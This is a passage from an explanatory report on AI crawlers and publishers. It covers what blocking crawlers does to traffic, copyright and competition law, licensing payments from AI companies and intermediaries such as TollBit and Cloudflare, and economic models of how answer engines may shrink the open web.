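The first version of the study, from December 2025, gave alarming results. Blocking appeared to reduce total monthly visits by 23% and visits by people by 14%. A revision in April 2026 cut the estimate to about 7% of weekly visits over the six weeks after a site blocked. The revised analysis uses only data from before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so that the summaries wouldn't confuse the results. It has three separate measures of traffic:

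| Source of traffic data | Estimated effect of blocking | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb (estimated total visits) | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush (tries to filter out bots) | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (browsing by a panel of US households) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

A fall in total visits could just mean that fewer bots came, which is what the publishers wanted. The Comscore panel is therefore the most important of the three, because it records what people did. Its estimate is close to the others, but its range includes zero. Two other statistical methods applied to the same panel gave falls of 6.3% and 1.8%, and only the first was distinguishable from zero. PPC Land describes the decline as visible in human browsing data, which slightly overstates these results. When Zhao and Berman extended the period, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after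 about 20 weeks.

They also estimated how blocking affected traffic at the 500 largest news sites, grouped by Semrush rank. Traffic fell by an estimated 6.7% for the top 50 and 3.4% for the next 50, and rose by 1.7% for the other 400. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect depends on a site's size. The range for the 400 smaller sites runs from a fall of 9.3% to a rise of 13.9%, which includes the estimate for the top 50. Traffic estimates are also less accurate for small sites.

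Zhao and Berman ruled out several other explanations. Sites that were already losing traffic were no more likely to block. When the researchers assigned random blocking dates to sites, they found no similar fall. Nineteen of the 24 publishers changed only the rules for AI crawlers in robots.txt when they started blocking, and the other five did not change the rules for search engines.

It is much less clear how blocking could have caused the fall. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots that can't read a publisher's pages mention it less often, so fewer people think of visiting it directly. They think lost links are a less likely cause, because AI services sent few visitors before May 2024.

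The timing makes the first explanation doubtful too. Most of the blocks began in mid-to-late 2023, and publishers usually blocked OpenAI's crawlers first. Blocking a training crawler changes the data available for future models, but it can't remove a newspaper's content from the current model within six weeks. Blocking live fetches could have an effect that quickly, but those fetches seem unlikely to have produced 7% of the visits to CNN in 2023, since chatbots supplied under 1% of publishers' referred page views even two years later.

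The result could be a coincidence. For example, five of the 30 sites cover sport, and their traffic follows the sporting calendar. If sports sites were unevenly divided between those that blocked crawlers in the autumn of 2023 and those that held off, the start of the American football season could look like an effect of blocking. With so few sites, some with the same owner, several unusual months could shift the result.

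The 7% figure is probably a high estimate of a short-lived loss. The study measured the effect of disallowing crawlers in robots.txt, not of charging them. It also ended before AI search was widely used, so a site that refuses an answer engine today could lose more visitors than one that did so in 2023. Zhao and Berman point out that some publishers might accept that loss in exchange for a stronger position in licensing talks.

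### Whether US law requires payment

If the law required AI companies to buy a licence, a site could collect money even from a company whose crawler it had failed to block. In the United States, whether they need a licence depends mainly on fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, and in AI cases they have paid most attention to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

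Three rulings in 2025 had different outcomes. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a competing search tool for lawyers. Ross appealed. The tool didn't generate text, so the case is an imperfect guide to chatbots. In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of authors, largely because they offered little evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases if authors brought better evidence.

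Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement resolved the claim over pirated copies, after Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. It therefore didn't set a price for training data, though people sometimes cite it as one. A website that sends its articles to anyone who requests them can't easily claim that a crawler pirated them.

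Metered pricing might affect future rulings, because it creates a market that unpaid copying could harm. If AI companies routinely paid a cent a page, a publisher could claim the unpaid fees as a loss. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of reasoning about training licences. A judge who counts a missing fee as harm has to assume that the publisher was entitled to it, which is what the case is meant to decide. Bibas took the opposite view and counted the possible market for AI training data against Ross.

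These cases were about training. An answer engine affects the publisher's market more directly than training does when it fetches today's article and summarises it for someone who would otherwise have read it. In the autumn of 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation was asking a US court to distinguish between these two uses.

Publishers have also tried to give robots.txt legal force. US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and the publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI did this by ignoring the file. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A server that withholds a page until someone pays comes closer to controlling access, so a publisher would have a better argument against a scraper that got past a 402 reply. The publisher would first have to find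 out who ran the scraper.

Some in the advertising industry want Congress to settle the matter. In February 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, released a draft bill to protect publishers from AI scraping, called the AI Accountability for Publishers Act (The Current's *The battle between news publishers and AI bots is heating up*).

### The European opt-out

Publishers in the European Union have a clearer right to refuse. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. Copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving this right, and for material on the web the reservation should be machine-readable. AI companies can mine a publisher's pages for free unless it reserves its rights, in which case it can charge them for a licence. A separate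 exception for research organisations applies even if a publisher opts out.

The directive doesn't name a particular file or format. Thunderbit, a company that sells scraping software, says publishers and their lawyers settled on robots.txt during 2024 and 2025, but in March 2026 the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, recommended thirteen different techniques. Of the sites covered by IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41.3% told the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that AI developers use, to stay out completely, and 38.5% refused ByteDance's Bytespider.

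The same line in robots.txt may be only a request in the United States but a legal reservation of rights in the EU. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the companies that signed a code of practice promising to use crawlers that follow robots.txt.

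A legal right to refuse crawlers doesn't guarantee that they will obey, though. TollBit found that in the first half of 2026 bots ignored the robots.txt rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American one, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the sample were European, and data from Cloudflare and DataDome don't show the wider gap in scraping that TollBit reports, so the comparison may reflect which publishers use TollBit. Still, these figures show no sign that Europe's stronger law has made bots more likely to respect sites' rules there.

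European courts have also begun to limit what the mining exception covers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, and held that the exception didn't cover this. The ruling helps owners of distinctive text that a model can repeat word for word. A local paper would find it much harder to prove its case if its report on the city budget had only slightly affected a model's parameters.

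### Competition measures against Google

Copyright law does little to help publishers with Google if they can't risk enforcing their rights against it. Competition authorities can address that problem directly by stopping Google from requiring publishers to allow AI use of their content as a condition of appearing in search results.

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews while remaining in search results. The proposal didn't set a payment. Google responded that it was exploring new controls of this kind.

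The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google paid publishers appropriately for using their pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, and whether publishers could refuse that use without losing their search traffic. Such investigations have no legal deadline and often take years.

An enforceable right to refuse only AI uses would make a publisher's threat to withhold content from Google believable. The threat would still be weaker than the one the publisher can make to OpenAI, because Google could answer most questions from sites that hadn't refused. If 50 papers report the same council vote and 49 opt out, Google could still summarize it from the fiftieth. Publishers with exclusive content would gain the most, and the others might have to negotiate as a group.

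## Who has been paid, how much, and through which intermediaries

The largest known payments from AI companies to publishers are fixed annual fees to a few big media groups. Many more sites have been paid by use, but most of the amounts are small, and few of the companies involved publish their figures.

### Fixed fees for large publishers

News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, has two of the biggest known deals. OpenAI pays it an average of about $50 million a year, partly in credits. Meta will pay it up to $50 million a year for three years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

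Meta signed seven such deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue*, has since signed one too. The parties have disclosed little about the terms, but an executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. called its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

Company accounts provide limited evidence of AI payments. People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and said that Meta and Apple News were significant contributors. But Apple News is an app in which people read articles, and "other" could include revenue unrelated to AI. The $52.7 million is therefore the most People Inc. could have earned from AI licences that quarter, and the true figure could be far lower.

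Publishers with licences also got many more clicks from AI services at first than publishers without them, according to *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), an analysis from the US think tank Brookings. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click rates from AI services fell about sixfold, so a publisher renewing its licence now would be wise to value the deal by its fee alone.

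### What the metered schemes have paid

TollBit has given the most useful figure on charging by the visit. In April 2026 its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, said that nearly 20% of the nearly 7,000 sites in its network had made money from its bot paywall, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. Those sites earned between hundreds and tens of thousands of dollars a month. His figures imply that somewhat under 1,400 sites had been paid and about 5,600 had not.

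Without an average, we can't tell whether that range reflects a healthy market or a handful of successes. The paid sites would have to average about $3,000 a month each for their combined income to match the most that Meta may pay News Corp. The 20% may also understate what an established site can expect, because the network was growing quickly. Akamai put the network at just over 3,000 sites in September 2025, so many of the 7,000 had probably joined too recently to earn much.

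Cloudflare doesn't appear to have published any results. Pay Per Crawl has been running for 17 months, and Cloudflare is still taking applications for the private beta. The company has not named the crawlers that pay or disclosed what share of the money it keeps, as Rijo notes. He calculates that a million paid fetches at the minimum price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. At that price, it would take 50 billion fetches a year to match Meta's top payment to News Corp. Pay Per Use is only two months old, so its lack of results means little. But a company that sells a payment service has good reason to advertise large payouts, so Cloudflare's silence about Pay Per Crawl suggests that there haven't been many.

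Google has started paying some sites too, even though hardly any of them could realistically block it. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes its "AI contribution pilot", which pays when a publisher's content contributes "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Participants see a monthly amount in Search Console, Google's control panel for site owners, but no explanation of how Google calculated it.

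The amounts vary enormously. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* put the number of paid sites at roughly 100, and Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, sets out the earnings that The Information reported:

- One early participant earns more than $1 million a year.
- A later one had collected $50,000 to $60,000 so far.
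- Several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months, which was under 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

The 0.1% average that a trade video later gave for everyone in the pilot can't be right. The $1 million was a meaningful share of the early participant's revenue, but for it to be 0.1%, that publisher would have needed $1 billion in advertising revenue.

According to Google's help pages, a web page earns money only if it shapes what the model writes. A page that merely confirms a fact, or that Google links after writing the answer, earns nothing. This definition of contribution is sensible, but publishers can't use it to check their payments, because a visible link doesn't mean that Google owes them anything. Several larger publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot looked like legal cover. The European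 Commission is examining whether Google pays publishers appropriately, and even small payments could help the company's case.

### What each AI visit would have to earn

These payments are far from replacing the income lost with readers. Suppose a site has a million human visits a month and earns $10 per thousand, or one cent a visit. If it loses 30% of those visits, its monthly income falls from $10,000 to $7,000. At one AI visit for every 31 human visits, the ratio on TollBit's sites in late 2025, the remaining 700,000 human visits come with about 22,600 AI visits. To recover the lost $3,000, the site would need about 13 cents from each AI visit, or $1.33 if only one in ten is paid for.

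An AI visit has to earn 13 times as much as a human visit because the site has lost 13 human visits for every AI visit it receives. A smaller loss makes the task easier:

| Human visits lost | Income lost per month | AI visits per month | Needed per AI visit if all pay | Needed per paid visit if one in ten pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $600 | 30,300 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| 15% | $1,500 | 27,400 | $0.05 | $0.55 |
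| 30% | $3,000 | 22,600 | $0.13 | $1.33 |

The first row matches the average fall in page views that Chartbeat measured across its publishers in a year. If every bot paid, a site with that drop could break even at two cents a visit, which isn't an unreasonable price. But bots that ignore robots.txt or pass as human readers won't pay, and the assumption that one in ten would pay is only a guess.

At one cent per AI visit, the site that lost 30% of its readers would collect $226 a month if every bot paid, or $23 if one in ten did. The $226 is close to the bottom of TollBit's range. If the site instead joined Google's pilot and earned as little as the small sites there, it would get less than $10 a month.

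Cloudflare's Matthew Prince expects much lower prices and far more traffic. Rijo reports that Prince has talked of crawlers paying "a thousandth of a penny" or another fraction of a penny per access, and of automated traffic reaching a thousand times human traffic by about 2031. If all of that traffic paid a thousandth of a penny per request, the site in the example would collect $7,000 a month from 700 million requests. Sending that many text pages would cost about $3,500 at the bandwidth price used earlier, leaving $3,500 to cover the $3,000 loss. Prince's plan could therefore just about work for this site, but only if nearly every bot paid. Much of today's automated traffic is unrelated to AI, and Prince admits that all his earlier predictions about bot traffic were wrong.

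Brookings objects to using lost visits to measure what AI companies owe. Publishers' articles also helped models learn to write and reason, and they keep answers accurate and up to date, so a fair price might be well above break-even. That is a reasonable argument about what publishers deserve, but a site still has to pay its staff next month, and in this example the money won't cover what it has lost.

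### Why a few publishers get most of the money

Brookings notes that individual deals mostly go to publishers with national or global brands, which are also the most capable of suing. A licence from one of them gives an AI company protection from a lawsuit as well as access to articles. A hobbyist with a website about steam engines has the same copyright protection but can't afford to enforce it, so an AI company gains little by paying for a licence.

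Large publishers also have an advantage because negotiating one contract for dozens of titles is less work for an AI company than negotiating a separate one for each. Most contracts are secret, so a smaller publisher that does get a meeting can't look up what others were paid. Brookings adds that even publishers with deals often don't know how much AI companies use their work, so they are "negotiating blind".

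Freshness and rarity matter too, and they don't always favour the largest publishers. An AI model's training data doesn't include this week's news, and unique sources are hard to replace. In Google's pilot, sites with devoted readers in niches such as anime and gaming tend to earn more. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Davies that good journalism about products could support Meta's shopping features, which would make Condé Nast more valuable to Meta than its size suggests.

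Prince expects local news and distinctive communities such as Reddit to get the highest prices, but Brookings finds local newspapers "effectively absent" from the licensing market. Both could be right, because income depends on volume as well as price. Reddit can combine a high price with enormous demand, whereas few people outside a town will ask about its school board's decisions. If AI agents opened a town paper's pages 2,000 times in a month and paid five cents each time, the paper would earn $100.

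Brookings lists non-English publishers among those the market leaves out, along with indigenous and ethnic media. Meta has made a deal with France's *Le Monde* and has reason to make more as its assistant enters new countries and people there ask about local politics and sport. But a leading national newspaper can answer many of those questions, so Meta has less need to pay smaller ones.

### Whether metering helps small sites

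Metering's supporters say that it lets small sites charge without negotiating. For example, TollBit has an agreement with Arc XP, the *Washington Post*'s publishing platform, which hosts more than 2,500 media sites. Those sites can now use TollBit to charge bots through software they already have, without the engineering work that setup would otherwise require. Neither company charges publishers for the tools. Even a site that earns $200 a month comes out ahead if joining costs it almost nothing and no AI company would have offered it a contract.

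The figures support a modest version of this claim. TollBit has paid about 1,400 sites, far more than the number of publishers with known individual deals, and Google's pilot has appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones. Davies wrote in 2025 that publishers without the clout for a big deal had seen no return at all, but some have since been paid. Brookings therefore goes too far in describing small publishers as absent from the market "entirely".

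But $200 a month covers web hosting and not a reporter's salary, and four in five TollBit sites earned less than that. Panigrahi's figures also don't show how big the successful sites were. TollBit's customers include *Time* and Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, so some of the sites earning tens of thousands of dollars a month may belong to companies that could have negotiated their own deals. To show that metering helps small publishers, TollBit would need to publish earnings by size of site.

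### The companies in the middle

A small site that wants to charge AI companies needs another company to identify the bots and collect the money. By Brookings' count, the number of these intermediaries has grown from a handful in 2024 to more than a dozen. They include Cloudflare, Microsoft and TollBit, as well as start-ups such as ScalePost and Created by Humans. With so many competitors, the market doesn't look concentrated yet.

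Brookings expects the market for these payment services to consolidate. The start-ups that run them depend on venture capital, whose investors usually want to sell their stakes eventually, and the likeliest buyers include the technology companies that the start-ups charge. An AI company that bought a payment service could see what its rivals paid and how low a price each publisher would accept. Brookings compares this with online advertising, where many independent companies gave way to what it calls Google's illegal monopoly. Google built that position partly by buying DoubleClick, which supplied the software that publishers sold advertising space through. Brookings gives no example of an AI company buying a licensing start-up, so the comparison is a warning and not evidence that the same thing is happening.

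Brookings describes a "double bind" in which AI products reduce publishers' traffic, pushing publishers toward licensing income, while the companies behind those products increasingly run the licensing systems. Microsoft buys articles through a marketplace it owns. Google decides what each page contributed to its own answers and how much to pay for it.

Cloudflare has no popular assistant that would benefit from cheap articles, but it does business with the companies it is supposed to charge, including OpenAI, which pays it for hints about changed pages. It also controls access to a large part of the web. Other intermediaries usually need a content delivery network to send bots to them, as TollBit does through its integration with Akamai. A network could favour its own payment service over an outsider's, or demand a share of the outsider's income.

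Cloudflare argues that publishers would have nothing to sell without a company of its size. In *A Spotify model for AI*, its chief strategy officer, Stephanie Cohen, tells Morrissey, "If you don't have scarcity, there's no market." An AI company can usually replace a single site that blocks its crawlers, but when a network blocks them by default on many sites, the company has fewer alternatives and more reason to pay. Cohen argues that changing the defaults was the only way to start a market, and points to music, where Spotify grew after the file-sharing service Napster had made songs free.

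This is a good argument, but it also supports much of Brookings's concern. Cloudflare can create scarcity only because so many sites depend on it, and the same dependence would let it set terms for both sides. The scarcity also has limits. Cloudflare later softened the strict plan described in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) for mixed-purpose crawlers, which left pages scarcer for OpenAI than for Google.

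Cohen also says that site owners, not Cloudflare, decide which bots to admit, and Prince says that a customer can leave in 30 seconds. Both points are true, but many owners never change a default setting, and a site that leaves Cloudflare also loses access to its billing system. If the main AI companies bought content only through Cloudflare, a site that left would lose its income from them.

If every network and AI company could read the same prices and licence terms, a publisher could change intermediaries without starting again, and the intermediaries would have to compete on fees. Paul Bannister of Raptive told Davies in 2025 that a market needed obstacles to free scraping, a clear pricing model and a way to measure how much content AI companies use. Publishers now have more obstacles to scraping, but there are several competing pricing models, and publishers still rely largely on the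 AI companies' own counts of use.

In the break-even example, if an intermediary kept 30% of each payment, the site would have to charge 19 cents instead of 13. Cloudflare has not disclosed its share, so a publisher cannot do this calculation before joining.

Publishers can also sell together, which gives small sites some of the bargaining power that News Corp has alone. The Internet Licensing Collective, the new name for the group behind the RSL standard, accepts publishers of all sizes. Its co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione that the percentage a customer pays rises with its revenue, so a new search company can afford to join. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated in November 2026 that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That estimate comes from an economic model. The only real test so far is Yahoo's deal, and Yahoo won't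 say what it pays. Yahoo also helped write the RSL standard, so its decision to sign is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would.

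## Whether charging keeps content being made

An answer engine needs web pages to answer from. If its answers take away the visits that fund those pages, people will write fewer new ones, and the answers will get worse. We might therefore expect AI companies to pay websites voluntarily, as a bakery pays for flour.

Several answer engines use the same pages, and each company would rather the others paid to keep those pages online. Suppose a website about hiking trails needs $100 a month to keep going, and five companies each earn $30 a month from answers that use it. Together they would lose $150 a month if the site closed, but no company would spend $100 to avoid losing $30. Charging for access solves this if the site can shut out engines whose owners don't pay. It could charge each company $20, which would cover the $100 and leave each company $10 better off than if the site closed. If the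 engines can get the pages anyway, the site has to rely on donations.

There is now stronger evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites two randomised experiments in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. These experiments avoid the main weakness of Pew's figures, which compared different searches. The summaries appeared on about 40% of US searches by mid-2026, so if clicks were spread evenly across searches, websites would lose about 16% of their clicks from Google. Total readership may hold up better. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports an early finding that overall traffic to US news sites stayed stable after the summaries arrived, relative to traffic in the EU, which didn't have them yet.

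### A model of the shrinking web

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) turns the argument into a mathematical model. It treats the pages crawlers can reach as a commons, like a fishery that every boat can use and nobody restocks.

The model has publishers and an answer engine. Each publisher has a quality, θ, between 0 and 1. The engine has an extraction rate, *e*, the share of a page's value that it keeps without sending back a visit. The rate is 0 for a traditional search engine and 1 for an engine that answers everything itself and sends nobody to the publishers.

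Each publisher decides whether to let the crawler in. If it does, it earns *r*(1 − *e*)θ, where *r* is the income a publisher of the highest quality would earn from full search traffic. If it blocks the crawler, it earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the income per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and loyal readers, and κ is the fixed cost of closing the site to the crawler.

Peyronnet's worked example amounts to setting *r* at $100, ω at $60 and κ at $30. The best publisher can make $30 by closing, so it stays open as long as the engine keeps less than 70% of the value. If the engine keeps 72%, the publisher would make $28 by staying open, so it closes. A publisher of half the quality would make $14 by staying open and nothing by closing, so it stays open. The best publishers therefore leave the open web first, and the average quality of what remains falls.

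Extraction also leaves less money for new pages. Publishers add content at the rate *n*(*e*) = π*r*(1 − *e*)μ(*e*), where π is the amount of new content that a dollar of income produces and μ(*e*) is the number of publishers still open, weighted by quality.

Finally, content goes out of date faster. Engines can easily extract lasting material, such as an explanation of how vaccines work, so publishers move toward live data and other material that soon loses its value. Peyronnet assumes that the share of value lost each period, λ(*e*), rises linearly with *e*.

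Together these give the change in the stock of content, *N*:

```
change in N = n(e) × N × (1 − N/K) − λ(e) × N
```

*K* is the most content the web could hold, given limits such as readers' attention. The stock of content levels off at *N* = *K*(1 − λ/*n*), when new content is added as fast as old content goes out of date. If λ is larger than *n*, the stock shrinks toward zero. The erosion threshold is the extraction rate at which λ equals *n*.

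In the worked example, the stock settles at two-thirds of capacity if the engine keeps 50% of the value and at one-third if it keeps 70%. The stock disappears at about 74%. Peyronnet chose the numbers to demonstrate the mathematics rather than estimating them from data, so 74% isn't a forecast. The example does show that the decline can be gradual for a long time and then very steep.

### Why more engines make it worse

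An engine that optimizes only for today's answers treats existing pages as fixed. It will raise its extraction rate at least until the best publishers start to leave, because a higher rate has no immediate downside before then. In some versions of the model, this takes it past the erosion threshold. A single engine that optimizes for the long run stops at a much lower rate, 54% in the example.

Even long-term planning isn't enough when there are several engines. An engine that holds back gives up the whole gain from extracting more, but with five engines it gets only a fifth of the benefit of the content it saves. The extraction rates below are Peyronnet's, and the other columns follow from his formulas.

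| Number of engines | Extraction rate | Stock of content, as a share of capacity | Engines' combined payoff (one engine = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 63% | 100 |
| 2 | 62% | 52% | 95 |
| 5 | 69% | 36% | 74 |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 63 |
| 50 | 72% | 14% | 27 |

The engines would all do better if they held back together. In the model, they have equal market shares, but Peyronnet notes that with unequal shares, concentration would matter more than the number of engines. By that logic, Google has more reason to hold back than its smaller rivals do.

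Users don't correct the problem because, in the model, they prefer a direct answer to a link for any given set of pages, and one person's clicks don't affect what publishers write. In the long run, though, users are best off with an extraction rate no higher than the one a single far-sighted engine would choose. A company that judges each change by whether users like today's answers could keep raising its rate without noticing the damage.

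### What the remedies change

Peyronnet considers several ways to keep the stock from collapsing:

| Remedy | What happens | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Referral floor | The engine commits to sending back a minimum number of visits for the pages it crawls | Lowers the extraction rate |
| Shorter answers | The engine answers the question but leaves the full data behind a link | Lowers the extraction rate |
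| Pay-per-crawl | The site charges for each fetch | Makes staying open more profitable, so the best publishers stay longer |
| Payment for new production | The licence fee depends on how much new content a publisher makes, not on its archive | Raises the rate at which publishers add content |
| Payment by contribution | Each answer pays its sources according to what they added | Raises the income of useful sources |

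He also discusses collective bargaining and legally enforceable terms, which could help sites obtain the payments.

A lower extraction rate helps in every part of the model. In the worked example, cutting it from 70% to 60% raises the stock from 33% of capacity to 54%. If payment for new production instead raised the rate of new content by a fifth, the stock would rise to 44%, and the extraction rate at which it collapses would rise only from about 74% to 76%.

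Peyronnet concludes that payment alone can't fix the competition between engines, because each can still gain by keeping more visits for itself. This is true of a charge per fetch, which is the same whether or not the engine sends anyone to the site. A charge per answer might work better if it were high enough to make keeping visits expensive. Peyronnet's model can't show whether it would, because it doesn't subtract payments from the engines' earnings.

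Pay-per-crawl also rewards quality only if the engine has a credible estimate of what the content is worth and refuses to pay more. Suppose a careful report is worth 3 cents to an engine, a machine-written imitation is worth a tenth of a cent, and both sites ask for 2 cents. An engine that can tell them apart buys only the report. If it can't, and half the pages are imitations, the average page is worth 1.55 cents to it, so it buys neither. If both sites cut their price to 1.5 cents, it buys both, and the imitator makes more profit because its page cost almost nothing to write. That attracts more imitators, which lowers the average value again. Peyronnet's model leaves out this last step because it has a fixed set of publishers whose quality never changes.

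Engines can learn which sites are worth paying, but publishers will also learn what engines pay for. In their pricing test, Archer and colleagues assumed that an article's value rose with how often crawlers fetched it. A publisher that believed this would write more of whatever bots fetch most, such as reviews of expensive graphics cards, even if its readers wanted something else. Paying people to write without AI may not fully correct such distortions. In the model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), the availability of AI skews the mix of content that creators make under every payment scheme considered, unless the AI has learned the right mix perfectly.

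### Whether publishers and writers behave this way

In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority turned its January proposal into an order. On 31 August, Google introduced a setting that lets any website leave its AI features without a penalty in search. This allowed a test of whether publishers leave when they can.

Liu compared about 22,000 sites that blocked AI crawlers with 180,000 that didn't. Only a site's owner can see whether it has opted out of Google's AI Overviews, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in Google's results but were no longer cited in its AI Overviews. After a week, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the AI-blocking sites for which Liu had full records. By mid-November, the share of sites that went uncited hadn't risen. The only site whose owner publicly reported opting out was Zyppy, a search-marketing firm, and it came back after four weeks.

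This fits Peyronnet's prediction that nobody leaves until extraction is quite high. But Liu also suggests a reason for staying that the model leaves out. A site that opts out doesn't get its lost visits back, because Google still puts a summary above its link and writes it from other sources. If most publishers are in this position, the web will lose more from good sites staying open with less money to spend on writing than from those that shut crawlers out.

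A site loses much less by blocking training crawlers, and the better sites do seem to be the first to do it. Peyronnet cites a finding that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. Liu cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. Another study that Peyronnet cites found that these refusals didn't reduce AI models' general knowledge, but that refusals by major publishers did hurt the models' performance in specialised fields. For Fagan (2026), the practical question for licensing is when losing content harms AI models and society.

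The best evidence that people make less content comes from stock photography. Peukert reviews four studies of photo platforms that used images for AI or accepted AI-generated ones, and three found that contributions fell by about 20%. None could identify the cause, so it's unclear whether paying photographers would reverse the decline. Payment might bring back those who resent unpaid training, but perhaps not those who can't compete with AI images.

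News publishers hadn't cut back in the same way by May 2024. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) found that editorial jobs made up a growing share of publishers' new job advertisements. The publishers didn't produce text faster, but interactive elements on their pages rose by 68% relative to retail websites. That could be an early sign of the move away from lasting text that Peyronnet describes. But the study's main period ends too early to show what publishers do after losing clicks to AI Overviews.

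Money can lead to more creative work, depending on what it pays for. Peukert cites a study of Italian opera, which found that composers wrote more and better operas in the regions where Napoleon's conquests introduced copyright. Later extensions of copyright on existing works mostly raised prices and produced little new work. A fee for an archive has the same weakness, because the publisher receives it whether or not it hires another reporter. This is the main argument for tying payments to new work.

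### Why payments can be too low even with strong rights

Creators might not get a good price even if all unpaid copying stopped. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which creators fully control their work but a single AI company sets the prices.

Suppose each hour a writer spends on an article is worth $10 to an AI company. Her first hour costs her $1 in other work she gives up, the second $2, and so on up to $10 for the tenth. Ten hours would be best for the two of them together, but to get ten hours the company has to pay $10 for each, which leaves it no profit. It makes the most, $25, by paying $5 an hour, and at that rate she works only five hours.

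Dai and colleagues find that this shortfall of one half applies to the most original creators. Creators who cover what everyone else covers can reach about 79% of the ideal effort. Their ideal is lower, because a tenth report on the same event adds little, but the AI company still has to pay enough to get the event covered. Strong rights therefore do the least to correct underpayment for original work.

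More AI companies would probably help in this market, because the writer can refuse to sell and the companies would have to bid against each other for the writer's time. In Peyronnet's model, more companies make things worse, because they can take content without buying it and so deplete it faster.

### When payment replaces readers

Payment can also weaken an AI company's reason to send creators customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells photographers' pictures alongside AI images trained on them. If the platform doesn't pay for training, photographers stay only as long as their pictures sell, and those who leave take their training data with them. The platform therefore keeps the price of the photographers' pictures low enough to attract buyers.

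If the platform has to share its AI revenue, photographers can live on that instead of sales of their pictures. The platform can then raise the price of those pictures and steer buyers toward AI images without losing its training data. The table shows the results of putting sample values into Luo and colleagues' formulas, assuming that one photographer is somewhat better than the other and that photographers receive half of the shared revenue.

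| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| AI images' share of sales | 52% | 95% |
| Better photographer's share | 34% | 5% |
| Weaker photographer's share | 14% | 0% |
| Weaker photographer's income | 100 | 570 |

The AI images have the same quality and price in both columns. Both photographers earn more with payment, but buyers are worse off. Luo and colleagues hold the quality of the photographers' work fixed and let the photographers decide only whether to stay and share their data, so their model can't show whether a photographer who no longer sells to anyone would keep taking good pictures.

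An answer engine decides how prominently to link to a newspaper, though it doesn't set the newspaper's subscription price. If it pays the paper enough to survive, it has less need to send the paper readers. Peyronnet wants engines to pay sites and return more visits, but Luo and colleagues give a reason to expect that payment might reduce visits. That could leave a publisher worse off if it relies on readers becoming subscribers or donors.

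### What a price costs everyone else

Any price turns away some uses that would have cost almost nothing to serve, as it did in the test by Archer and colleagues. Peukert estimates the size of such losses for AI as a whole. His model adds up the yearly benefits to AI users, AI companies and creators, and subtracts the costs of administration and of making new work. He compares four systems:

| System | Total yearly benefit |
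|---|---|
| AI companies use everything for a modest fee set by a regulator | $98.8 billion |
| Owners and AI companies negotiate licences | $84.6 billion |
| AI companies use everything for free | $79.8 billion |
| AI companies use everything for free unless owners opt out | $73.9 billion |

Negotiated licences do better than free use because they pay for new work, but worse than the regulated fee because AI companies can't reach agreement with every owner and higher fees raise the price of AI for users. Creators would strongly prefer to negotiate because they keep about $32 billion a year that way, while the regulated fee does little more than cover their costs.

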